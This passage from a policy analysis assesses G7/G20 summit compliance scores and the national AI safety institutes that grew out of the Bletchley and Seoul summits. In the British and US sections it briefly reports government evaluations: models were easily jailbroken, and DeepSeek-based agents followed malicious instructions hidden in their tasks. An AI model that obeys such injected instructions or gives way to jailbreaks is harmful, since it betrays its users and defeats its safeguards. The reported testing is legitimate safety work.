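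Hosting a summit seems to raise a country's score a little. Brazil tied for first place on the Rio commitments with 92%, although it had usually scored slightly below the G20 average. The final Rio report's table of members' scores since 2008 allows a rough test. Because Canada and Germany nearly always beat the average, the fairer test compares each host's position relative to the average in its hosting year with its usual position. On that measure, hosts did about six points better than usual, or eight without the 2008 summit, whose figure rests on a single commitment. Results varied widely between hosts. Only 11 of the 19 improved on their usual position, and India did worse.

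A host has had a year to steer the agenda towards subjects on which it is already active, and the group deliberately picks commitments that reflect the host's priorities. Either would give the host a small advantage even if hosting did not change its policy.

### Scores for AI commitments

G7 leaders made their first AI commitments at Charlevoix, Canada, in 2018. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, reports that members' compliance with the four scored AI commitments up to 2023 averaged 92%, well above the G7's average of 78%. He concludes that what G7 leaders promise together on AI, their governments then do at home. (Kirton wrote the paper for a round table that Amazon Web Services helped to organise.)

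The 2024 and 2025 reports add three commitments that the group labels as AI. The table lists all seven, which average 91%.

| Summit | AI commitments made | What the scored commitment asked for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Continue to explore ways of sharing AI research and good practice | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Aim to rally partners around a "human centric" approach to AI | 94% |
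| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | Have ministers set up a working group on generative AI | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 48 | Sustain programmes that help small businesses adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | (same summit) | Adopt AI to help build secure energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

Kirton's conclusion is stronger than these commitments support. The group scored seven of the 105 commitments, and most of the seven required little. A government can meet a pledge to "continue to explore" something by doing very little. The Charlevoix commitment came from a statement on AI, but its text is about reskilling in general. The Hiroshima commitment is the most concrete, because it required ministers to set up a specific process. They did, and it led to the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

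None of the seven is about testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. The nearest G7 commitment was made at Apulia, where the leaders said they were "committed to deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI". They wanted a shared understanding of risk management and progress on international standards. The researchers numbered this promise 2024-246 but did not include it among the 20 they scored, so the Toronto scores do not directly cover the AI safety institutes.

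Scores for digital subjects in general are lower than for AI. In *G7 France*, a book for the 2026 summit in Évian, Scott covers digitalisation, AI and quantum technology together and puts average compliance at 74% over 22 commitments, slightly below the G7's overall average. Governments may take AI more seriously than older digital subjects, or the AI commitments chosen for scoring may have been easier, and seven cases are too few to settle it.

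Kirton's G20 averages by subject include AI under digitalisation, which averages 75% compliance over 19 scored commitments. In her research for the group, Mary Zelenova lists mentioning AI among the factors associated with higher compliance on digital commitments. G20 leaders made only five commitments on AI at the Johannesburg summit, and Kirton describes most of them as unambitious and focused on Africa.

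After Apulia, the G7 Research Group also advised leaders that, to get their AI promises carried out, they should name the organisations responsible and commit specific sums, for example to AI safety research. The leaders' text on AI institutes includes neither a responsible organisation nor a specific sum.

### Objections and the group's answers

Researchers scored only 7% of commitments at Rio and 4% at Apulia, so the results depend heavily on which ones they choose. Wu and Kaur respond that the selection matches the proportion of commitments in each subject area and keeps summits comparable. This addresses the balance of subjects but not how difficult the commitments are. The rule that members must be able to comply to some degree within a year favours quick and easy promises, and the Hamburg figures suggest that the effect can be large. The same rule would have counted against several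 of the 2010 uranium pledges, which took years to carry out and were among the most valuable.

Relying on public sources creates a different bias. A government that publishes its decrees, budgets and press releases gives analysts more to find than a secretive one. The European Union, whose institutions publish a great deal, came first or joint first in all three recent reports. Saudi Arabia scored 50% on the Rio commitments and Russia 42%. Some of the gap between them and the EU is surely real, since Russia was fighting a war and at odds with most of the G20, but the scores can't show how much of it is due to some governments publishing more than others.

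The group seeks missing evidence by inviting anyone to comment on its reports. It keeps the comments anonymous and promises to revise a score if new material turns up. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen call their report "a living document". This is a sensible safeguard, but it probably works best for members whose officials reply, and those may be the members that already publish a lot.

Scores may also be inconsistent, because different analysts score different members and each commitment has its own guidelines. The fiscal pledge shows how much room this leaves for judgement. The Toronto researchers worked on the G20 reports with a team at a Russian state academy in Moscow until the 2023 New Delhi summit, and the two teams now publish separately. Comparing their scores on any commitment both teams have scored would show how much depends on the person scoring.

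Some errors are simpler, such as those in the final Rio report's table of past scores. The column for Rome in 2021 gives the United States a raw score of −0.38, which converts to 31%, but lists its percentage as 81%. Sixteen of the 20 members' raw scores in that column match the interim scores for Rio, so somebody probably pasted in the wrong numbers. The percentages look right and average 73%, but the raw average beside them, +0.26, converts to only 63%. Researchers using the raw scores would therefore put the Rome summit about ten percentage points too low.

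The group also has to defend its independence, because it runs conferences sponsored by various institutions and helps produce background books for the summits, with articles by leaders. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen reply that the compliance work is voluntary, receives no direct funding and is "entirely insulated" from those activities. Nothing in the scores suggests favouritism towards particular governments. Canada scores well, but it also did so in the years before it hosted in 2025, and Japan and Germany have had high scores too.

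The hardest objection to answer is that members get credit for routine policy. Analysts check whether a member did something that fits the promise, not whether it would have done so anyway. Every government makes budgets, supports its health system and polices its borders, so in any year analysts will find plenty of evidence for a promise to do those things. At Apulia all eight members scored +1 for reaffirming their commitment to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, which was already their stated position.

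In its prefaces, the Toronto group claims less for the scores than Kirton does in his article on AI. Introducing the Rio report, Kirton offers them as data for studying the causes of compliance, which leaves the causes still to be established. Wu and Kaur add that a −1 does not necessarily mean that a member was unwilling, because some policies take longer than one summit cycle to carry out. A +1 should be read with the same caution, because it does not show that the summit made any difference. To find out, researchers would need to compare members with similar non-members, as the ratification dates of the nuclear treaties allow, or with the same members' policies before the summit. The Toronto scoring period starts the day after the summit ends, and the scores include no such comparison.

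## G20 pledges checked against measured results

The Toronto researchers score whether G20 members took actions that fit a promise. For three promises, on output, trade barriers and fossil fuel subsidies, other organisations have measured what leaders said would change. In all three, the results look worse than the scores. For the output and subsidy promises, the table gives the average score for all the commitments scored from the summit where each was made.

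| Promise | Toronto score | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington 2008: no new trade barriers for 12 months | 79% at first, apparently about 40% in a later assessment | 179 harmful measures by G20 governments in a year |
| Pittsburgh 2009: phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies | 63% (summit average) | $916 billion of support worldwide in 2024, above the historical average |
| Brisbane 2014: raise joint output by 2% by 2018 | 63% (summit average) | An estimated gain of 1.2%, as of 2017 |

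### The Brisbane growth strategies

In February 2014 the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors set a goal of making the members' combined GDP at least 2% higher by 2018 than it would have been without new policies. The baseline was the IMF's October 2013 forecast, according to the *G20 Monitor*, a series from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

To reach that goal, each member brought a national growth strategy to the Brisbane summit that November. These strategies are the G20's nearest equivalent to house gifts, because each government wrote its own promises. Together they contained more than 1,000 measures.

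In September 2014 the IMF and the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, told ministers that the measures submitted so far would add an estimated 1.8% if governments carried them out in full, and warned of high implementation risks. By the time of the summit the estimate had risen to 2.1%, enough to meet the leaders' goal before they had to pass any laws. The G20 Research Group notes that a quarter of the 2.1% came from spillovers, such as one country's growth raising demand for another's exports.

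IMF, OECD and World Bank staff then checked about a third of the measures, which they called key commitments. They counted a measure as fully implemented once a government had taken the required legal or administrative steps, and gave no partial credit for work in progress. They published their first results in *Quantifying the Implementation of G-20 Members' Growth Strategies* (2015). Their 2016 and 2017 updates also covered the new measures members had brought to the Antalya and Hangzhou summits.

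| Date of check | Brisbane measures implemented | Antalya measures implemented | Hangzhou measures implemented | Estimated gain in output by 2018 | Gain if members also finished everything outstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 49% | – | – | 0.8% | – |
| August 2016 | 55% | 45% | – | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Spring 2017 | 61% | 62% | 36% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

After two and a half years, governments had carried out about 60% of the key Brisbane measures. Trackers of the 2010 house gifts counted about 80% as carried out after less than two years, but their list was much shorter and included many easy steps.

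At first the economic gain lagged behind implementation. By October 2015 members had implemented almost half the key commitments but achieved only a little over a third of the promised gain. The IMF and OECD said this was because several large countries were behind the average and many of the finished measures had little effect on GDP.

The estimated gain of 1.2% in 2017 includes measures that members added after Brisbane, so the original strategies had delivered less. Staff called full implementation of all outstanding measures "highly unlikely", and even full implementation would have raised the total to only about 1.4%.

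At their 2018 summit, G20 leaders wrote in the *Buenos Aires Action Plan* that they had achieved "more than half" of the growth ambition and would reach the rest later than planned because of slow implementation. They still expected the long-run effect to exceed 2%.

All these gains are model estimates. OECD staff estimated how far each reform would raise productivity or the supply of labour. IMF staff put those estimates and the planned infrastructure spending into a model of the G20 economies to estimate the effects on investment, household income and trade. The 1.2% does not appear in the national accounts, because it is the difference from what would have happened without these measures.

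Actual growth in those years was mixed. In September 2016 the OECD's head, Angel Gurría, said the world economy was "stuck in a low-growth trap" (The Diplomat, 2016). Two years later the IMF expected world growth of 3.7% for 2018, the same as in 2017. This evidence doesn't show whether the strategies worked.

To try to count only additional measures, staff left out any that members had already promised at the previous summit, that the IMF had already built into its October 2013 forecasts, or that were well advanced by September 2013. For the later strategies they also removed repeats, and classed only 56% of the key Antalya commitments and 63% of the Hangzhou ones as new. Neither the house-gift trackers nor the Toronto group screened commitments this way.

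Sceptics thought that the pledges still included too many reforms that were not new. BOOM's *G20 leaders falling US$4 trillion short of growth target*, a commentary on the Antalya summit, argues that members' commitments duplicated one another and covered reforms they were already planning. A government could easily have planned a reform in 2013 without telling the IMF. The Lowy Institute's *Why the G20's growth pledges have foundered*, another commentary, points out that the IMF's forecasts had mentioned the strategies only once, in a scenario where they had little effect by 2018. It takes this to mean that the IMF either expected the measures to happen anyway or doubted that governments would carry out the large new ones.

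The Toronto scores do not test the 2% goal directly. *G20 Compliance Assessments, 2008–2015* (Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov, 2018) reports an average of +0.25, or 63%, for the 17 scored Brisbane commitments. That is close to the 61% of key measures implemented by 2017, but only by coincidence, since the Brisbane commitments covered many subjects.

In the 2018 Buenos Aires plan, G20 leaders admitted missing their growth goal and declared themselves "steadfast" in ensuring that growth is inclusive. The *2018 G20 Buenos Aires Summit Final Compliance Report* (Cicci, Han and colleagues, 2019) gave members an average score of +0.70, or 85%, for the promise on inclusive growth, while noting that the G20 had fallen short of its 2% target.

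Both findings can be true because a member could earn full marks without evidence that growth had become faster or more evenly spread. It only had to take some action in each of three areas: people and regions left behind, business and the labour market, and public institutions. Fourteen of the 20 members did so. Even sharing good practice with other countries counted towards compliance in the first two areas.

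### The promise not to raise trade barriers

On 15 November 2008, during the financial crisis, G20 leaders meeting in Washington promised that for 12 months they would "refrain from raising new barriers to investment or to trade in goods and services". They also promised not to restrict exports, and not to promote them in ways that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

Within about three months of the pledge, World Bank staff had found 47 new measures in force that restricted trade, and 17 of the G20 were among the governments responsible. They reported the count in *Trade protection*, a column on the economic policy site VoxEU. Russia had raised tariffs on used cars, and Indonesia had limited imports of clothes, toys and other goods to five ports and airports. Rich countries mostly used subsidies, including $42.7 billion proposed for their car industries. The count left out anti-dumping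 duties and bank rescues. The staff thought the effect on trade was probably marginal so far, and blamed the collapse in trade on the recession and a shortage of trade finance.

Global Trade Alert, a monitoring project launched in June 2009, used a wider definition that covered any state measure putting foreign firms, investors or workers at a disadvantage. A year after the pledge, it had found 179 harmful measures by G20 governments. On average, according to VoxEU's *Crisis-era protectionism one year after the Washington G20 meeting*, a G20 government "has broken the pledge" every other day. Across all countries, a third of the harmful measures were bailouts and other financial aid, mostly for sectors outside finance, and only a seventh were tariff increases.

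Some economists objected that governments raise some tariffs every year, so it was unfair to treat any increase as a breach. One suggested that changes affecting about 4% of a country's tariff lines (the product categories on which it charges duty) were routine. At least 14 countries, including China, the United States, Germany and Japan, still exceeded that level. But general tariff increases like those of the 1930s were rare. The harmful measures covered a quarter or more of tariff lines in only four countries.

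The leaders kept renewing the promise and also undertook to "roll back" the barriers they had already raised (Global Trade Alert's *What Restraint?*). In November 2014 the WTO counted 1,244 restrictive measures that G20 economies had introduced since the crisis, of which governments had removed only 282 (Regfollower, a tax news site). The WTO still thought the response more restrained than people had expected. Global Trade Alert, which uses a wider definition, counted more than 6,000 G20 measures favouring domestic firms in force by March 2018 (Global Solutions Initiative).

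The first compliance score was much higher. Larionova, Kirton and colleagues (2009), in *G20 Commitment on "Rejecting Protectionism" Compliance Performance*, covered 15 November 2008 to 25 March 2009, about a third of the period the leaders had promised. Ten of the 17 members scored received +1 and seven received 0. They gave the average as "0.58 (58%)", but the group's usual conversion makes it 79%. Bracht (2013), in *Comparison of G20 Compliance Scores, 2008–2012*, uses the 79% figure.

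Larionova and colleagues acknowledged that most G20 members had adopted protectionist measures. Two of their rules explain how the score could still be high:

- A member received −1 only if it both raised new barriers and promoted exports in ways that broke WTO rules. A member that only raised barriers received 0.
- The analysts judged every part of the promise by WTO law and treated members as "not guilty until proved otherwise". The WTO had not ruled on the car bailouts, so those did not count against anyone.

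The second rule removed much of the promise's content. WTO members may legally raise many tariffs up to agreed ceilings, so a promise to raise no new barriers goes further than WTO law. Argentina extended import licensing to 1,200 consumer goods, which the analysts called a legitimate right. Argentina scored 0 mainly because of its subsidies. The state of Victoria introduced a 40% local content rule for large government purchases, but Australia still scored +1 because the national government had not made the rule.

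Later assessments from Toronto are harsher. Marchyshyn's *G20 Performance on Trade*, published for the 2019 summit, gives −20% for the 2008 commitment against protectionism and −35% for its 2013 successor, the lowest of 20 trade commitments. The usual scale runs from 0 to 100%, so these are probably raw scores of −0.20 and −0.35, which convert to 40% and 33%. Another summary of the group's scores, on the Global Solutions Initiative site, gives 90% for the 2008 promise not to restrict exports.

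The figures are consistent if the group later scored the parts of the promise separately. Analysts had found in 2009 that no member seemed to have raised export restrictions and that several, notably China, had reduced them. Governments wanted to sell more abroad in a recession, so the promise on exports was easy to keep. Keeping the promise on imports meant resisting pressure from their own industries, and many governments did not.

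### The promise to phase out fossil fuel subsidies

At Pittsburgh in September 2009, G20 leaders promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies "over the medium term". They set no year and did not define "inefficient". Fifteen years later, *Closing off the taps* (London School of Economics, 2024) judged that the members had failed.

Worldwide government support for fossil fuels fell from $1,031 billion in 2023 to $916 billion in 2024, the latest year with a total, but remained above its historical average, according to the OECD's *Government support for fossil fuels remains high despite a 10% decline* (2025), which uses OECD and International Energy Agency figures. For the G20 alone, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation, counted a record $1.4 trillion of public money for coal, oil and gas in 2022. About $1 trillion of that was subsidies,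 mostly for consumers. IISD's *The G20 pledged to end fossil fuel subsidies in 2021* puts these subsidies at four times the previous year's level.

The change in subsidies since 2009 is harder to measure. When the leaders made the promise, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Fuel subsidy cuts welcome, but G20 leaders must work harder* put tax breaks and direct payments to fossil fuel companies at up to $300 billion. That figure excludes consumer subsidies, which made up most of the 2022 total, so the two cannot be compared.

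Energy prices also affect the totals. Where a government caps what drivers or households pay, the cost to the budget rises with the oil or gas price even if policy stays the same. The record total came in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and prices peaked. The OECD attributes the 2024 fall to lower emergency support as prices eased, so the fall is not good evidence of reform. The more useful finding is that many of the measures supporting fossil fuels remain in place.

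Energy prices cannot be the only reason fossil fuel subsidies rose, because G7 subsidies grew by more than $40 billion in 2023, after prices had started to come down (IISD's *How the G7 Can Advance Action on Fossil Fuel Subsidies in 2025*).

The G7 also set a deadline, which made its failure easier to see but did not prevent it. In 2016 its leaders promised to end inefficient fossil fuel subsidies by 2025. RenewEconomy's *Fossil fuel subsidies now more than $A2 trillion just in G7 countries* describes a study for Greenpeace Germany that used IMF data and found that the total had instead risen by 15%, from $1.18 trillion in 2016 to $1.36 trillion in 2023. Only Canada had cut its subsidies, by 11%. The totals are so large because the IMF's broad measure includes the cost of pollution and other damage that fuel prices leave out.

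Bracht gives only average compliance for the Pittsburgh summit as a whole, 63% across eight commitments or 67% across a larger set of 15. Kirton puts compliance on all energy commitments at 71%, based on 28 assessments. Those commitments cover more than subsidy reform, so the 71% does not measure compliance on subsidy reform alone.

An annual score is poorly suited to this promise. Because the promise has no final date, no government can be late, and a government that has reformed a single subsidy can get credit for work in progress while its total subsidy bill rises. The LSE researchers use a more demanding test, asking whether a country has committed to a date for ending its subsidies and whether it publishes a list of them.

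The G7 and G20 had included subsidy reform in their statements every year since 2009, but the G20 leaders did not repeat the promise at Johannesburg in November 2025 (IISD, *Solo Acts*, 2025).

### The G20@20 Review

At the 2024 Rio summit, G20 leaders asked their sherpas to assess the group's work since 2008. South Africa, which held the presidency in 2025, ran the review and released the final report that December. It drew on a survey of members and guest countries, written contributions, discussions among sherpas and an advisory panel (South Africa's G20 Presidency, *G20@20 Review Report*, 2025).

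Three-quarters of the members that answered the survey thought the G20's overall effectiveness had decreased, as did 43% of the guests, according to *G20@20 report*, an article in the South African newspaper The Citizen. All the reported percentages for members are multiples of five, which suggests that about 20 replied and around 15 saw a decline. Members blamed an ever-broader agenda and a lack of continuity between presidencies, and the review also cites geopolitical tension. Four-fifths disagreed that the number of sherpa working groups was adequate, and the report suggests merging, pausing or dropping some.

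The survey measures members' opinions of their own group. Bracht warned in 2013 that self-monitoring will always be limited, because members do not want to single out a country or give the group a very low score. That reluctance makes their admission of decline more believable. Compliance scores show less of a change, with Rio's 70% only a point below the long-run average in Kirton's data.

Members were more positive about particular achievements. The review credits the G20 with several steps taken in the two great crises of the period:

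- coordinated fiscal stimulus after 2008
- the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators
- the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks
- the Debt Service Suspension Initiative, which let the poorest countries postpone debt payments during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Common Framework for restructuring their debts

The report also names three longer-running programmes that are "widely regarded as having turned G20 commitments into tangible progress". They are the work on base erosion and profit shifting (multinational companies moving profits to low-tax countries), the Global Partnership for Financial Inclusion, and the Agricultural Market Information System, which shares data on food crops. These lists do not include the trade promise, the subsidy promise or the Brisbane growth goal.

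The tax work has the clearest record of outputs. By the end of 2018, a treaty to stop companies from exploiting gaps between tax agreements had come into force, and more than 80 jurisdictions were automatically exchanging information on financial accounts, according to the G20 leaders' plan from Buenos Aires. The review's largest claim, that swift action stopped two crises from becoming deeper downturns, is about an outcome, which is much harder to check.

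In January 2026 Kirton compared the review's recommendations with his group's compliance data. The review names 13 subjects on which the G20 should concentrate. He found that members had complied at or above the overall average of 71% on six of them (macroeconomic policy, financial regulation, employment, taxation, digitalisation and energy) and below it on five (climate, food, health, development and trade). The review left out terrorism (77%) and migration (74%), where compliance was above average.

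The match is weaker than that count suggests. Climate, food and health scored 70%, one point below the average. Kirton also treats crime and corruption, which scored 60%, as a subject the review dropped, although anticorruption is among the 13 it recommended. If crime and corruption is counted as recommended, and each subject is weighted by its number of assessments, the recommended subjects average 72% and the others 69%. The recommended subjects may be the right ones, but a three-point difference is weak support for choosing them.

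Kirton found a similarly small advantage for subjects that the review's list pairs with a specific international organisation, such as taxation with the OECD. These subjects average 74%.

The two sources also disagree on how much the G20 should take on. Members want fewer working groups, while Kirton favours more commitments. The United States planned only four working groups for its 2026 presidency.

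## AI safety institutes and other AI pledges made around summits

Researchers could compare the G20's growth and subsidy promises with economic forecasts and budget totals. AI safety has no similar total, so they have to judge the institutes by the simpler tests that trackers used for the Nuclear Security Summits' house gifts: when each one opened, its legal basis and funding, and what it has published.

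### What governments agreed at Seoul

Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley as separate national steps. The nearest thing to a joint pledge was the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which ten countries and the EU issued six months later, on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

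The signatories declared their "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding" of AI safety. Seven kinds of step follow, after the words "may include":

- using existing initiatives
- strengthening one another's research, testing and guidance
- sharing information about models, "as appropriate"
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets, "where appropriate"
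- setting up shared technical resources
- promoting good research security

The statement sets no deadlines or sums of money, gives no signatory a task of its own, and doesn't oblige anyone to open an institute. Leaders merely "commend" the work of creating or expanding such bodies. In the summit's main text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), they "support" existing efforts to do so.

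In its press release that day, the UK government said the signatories had "committed" to launching an international network, but the statement itself describes the network only as a "shared ambition".

Outsiders can check whether the network was created, whether its members tested models together, and whether they reported progress as the signatories said they intended to. By November 2024 the network existed and its members had run joint tests. Most of the other steps are too vague for anyone to fail at them. Institutes and companies usually share information about unreleased models under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders see only what they choose to publish.

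### Ten institutes compared

In mid-2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, listed Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore as having set up institutes since the Bletchley summit, and the EU as having an AI office with a safety unit. For those five, the Seoul statement endorsed bodies that already existed or were being launched at the summit.

The table covers them and five other governments. A dash means the table has no entry, though the institute may still have a budget or publications. The last column gives the latest change or, if there is none to report, the network's December 2025 membership list.

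| Government | Promised | Opened | Legal basis | Money and staff | First evaluation or research | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | November 2023, from an existing taskforce | Part of the science ministry, no statute | £100m at the start; over 30 technical staff by May 2024 | Tests of five models, May 2024 | Renamed February 2025; network coordinator from December 2025 |
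| US | November 2023 | February 2024, with its first director | Part of the federal standards agency, no statute of its own | $10m for 2024 | Draft guidance on misuse, July 2024 | Renamed, with a new mission, June 2025 |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | Part of a government technology agency | – | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming, September 2024 | Network member |
| EU | January 2024 | First half of 2024 | Commission decision, then the AI Act | More than 125 staff | Code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Network member |
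| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | Part of the industry ministry | C$50m over five years | – | Network member |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, from an existing university centre | Research centre at a university | S$50m for the original centre, 2022 | – | Network member |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute, later named in the AI Basic Act | About 30 staff planned | – | Network member |
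| France | January 2025 | January 2025 | A grouping of existing agencies, no legal entity | – | – | Network member |
| India | January 2025 | – | Part of a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | – | – | Not a network member |
| Australia | November 2025 | Due in early 2026 | Part of the industry ministry | A$29.9m | – | Network member since 2024 |

By the end of 2025, eight of the ten institutes had opened. By the house-gift trackers' standards, those eight would count as completed, and Australia's and India's as in progress. That is a completion rate of 80%, but with only ten cases, each institute changes the rate by ten points.

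All eight institutes opened within about seven months of being promised, which was possible because nearly all of them began inside existing organisations. Britain renamed a taskforce, Singapore designated a university centre, and South Korea put its institute inside a large state laboratory for electronics research. France's institute is a partnership between the national cybersecurity agency, a computer science institute, a metrology laboratory and a government data team, with no new organisation created. It would be fair to count this as an opening, since France had promised no more, but it involved much less than Britain's did.

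The funding figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods and some include work from before the institute existed, but they show that most of these bodies were small. Canada's C$50 million over five years comes to C$10 million a year, which would not pay for many of the computers and specialists that AI companies use.

Legislation protects few of the institutes. The EU's office has the strongest position because it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A South Korean law that took effect in January 2026 mentions the country's institute. In most of the other countries, a minister could change the institute's name, purpose or budget without a change in the law.

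Several governments announced or opened their institutes close to an international meeting. India and France announced theirs on 30 and 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Canada opened its institute nine days before the network's first meeting in November 2024, and South Korea opened its own six days after that meeting.

### Britain

The British institute had an easier start than the others because it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had been recruiting researchers for months with £100 million of initial funding. In November 2023 the government was therefore promising to continue and enlarge a body that already worked.

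Getting access to the companies' models was harder. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the institute test a model before release, although they had agreed to this at Bletchley.

On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit, the institute published its first results. It had tested five language models but did not name them or their developers. Some could answer expert-level questions in chemistry and biology. Several solved simple hacking exercises at school level but struggled with university-level ones. All five were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The models were already on the market, so these results did not show that testing before release was working.

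In November 2024, a year after Bletchley, the British and American institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release the previous month. Testers could routinely get round the model's built-in safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks. In December the institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1.

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the interior ministry. The change narrowed the institute's remit, but testing for dangerous abilities, the largest part of its work from the start, continued. By the end of 2025 it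 had evaluated more than 30 models.

There is some evidence that the institute's work has had practical effects. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. This is the company's own account, and OpenAI benefits from seeming cooperative. Still, a change to a named developer's product after a government test is a more direct effect than the nuclear training centres could show.

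The institute still depends on companies to give it access. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and to turn the institute into an independent public body. The Bletchley and Seoul texts required neither step, so the government could drop both without breaking a summit pledge.

### The United States

The Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly the American institute's first director in February 2024. It also set up a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to help write guidance. Congress provided $10 million for the year, about a tenth of what Britain had first given its taskforce.

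The institute published draft guidance in July 2024 on how developers could prevent the misuse of powerful models. In August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. The joint evaluations with Britain came out of those agreements.

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that censorship and regulation had been used under the guise of national security for too long.

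The new centre was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and voluntary standards. It would still assess risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it two new jobs, examining AI systems from rival countries and representing American interests against foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

The change showed in the centre's next publication, an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, released at the end of September 2025. In its tests, AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model evaluated were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The tests were similar to the earlier ones, but the published result now supported a national argument about whose models to buy.

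Cooperation with American companies continued more quietly. In the same month, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over the systems the agent was using. The company said it fixed them within one business day.

Whether the 2023 pledge survived depends on how one reads it. The United States still has a body that tests models, as Harris promised. But the institute she promised was also meant to help other agencies make rules, and its successor's founding statement presents regulation as a problem. A tracker that checked only for an office, a budget and reports would miss this difference.

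### Australia

Australia signed at Seoul in May 2024 without an institute and announced one 18 months later, on 25 November 2025. The government put it in the industry ministry, gave it A$29.9 million and said it would start work in early 2026. Its job is to monitor and test new AI systems, share what it learns, and advise the regulators that already oversee medicine, consumer products and other fields.

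Australia's delay in promising an institute did not breach the Seoul statement or keep the country out of the joint work. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), which reproduces the network's founding mission statement, describes its members as institutes "and government mandated offices" that work on AI safety and evaluation. Australia joined on those terms as a founding member, a year before it promised an institute.

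Australia's institute is hard for a tracker to assess because the result depends on the start date. It is the slowest of the ten when measured from the signature at Seoul, but the government's own promise made it due within a few months, about as fast as Japan's or Canada's. Measuring from that promise is fairer to the government, but it lets a country avoid being late by waiting to promise until it is nearly ready.

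The institute also came as the government was giving up its September 2024 proposal for ten mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk uses of AI. The national AI plan of December 2025 relied instead on existing laws, with the institute to advise on gaps. An Australian who wanted binding rules could reasonably see the institute as a substitute for them. Defenders of the plan could answer that regulators need technical advice whichever laws they enforce, and that existing law covers much of the harm AI can do.

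### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the clearest case of a Seoul ambition carried out. Ten members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul statement. They were nine of the eleven Seoul signatories and Kenya, which had not signed. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, did not join individually, but both belong to the EU, which did.

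The members had already carried out a first joint test by then. Several institutes ran the same evaluations on Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B to see how closely their results agreed, since small differences in how a laboratory sets up an evaluation can change a model's score. The evaluations covered general knowledge, performance in several languages, and the tendency to make things up when summarising or answering from a given text. In 2025 the members extended the exercise to more languages and to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

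After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) points out in its headline that the name no longer includes "safety", which the governments did not mention.

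By then the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, so the network was following two of its most important members. The new name is also a fair description of the group's work. The group compares ways of measuring models, as it did under its old name, and has never set limits on dangerous models or investigated companies.

The membership had not changed either. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) lists the same ten members as the founding statement. The United States had stayed, although its government distrusts international regulation, and India and China remained outside.

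The network has since concentrated on written guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that members met in Seoul to continue setting out best practice and published a document on it. An earlier post from the institute, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, did the same for the period before the New Delhi summit. The science is still unsettled, as the phrase "open questions" in both titles suggests.

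Guidance of this kind is an output, like the curricula that the IAEA's network of training centres drafted. The outcome would be institutes, companies or regulators changing how they test because of it. This is hard for outsiders to see, because evaluation reports seldom include the source of their methods.

### The companies' safety frameworks

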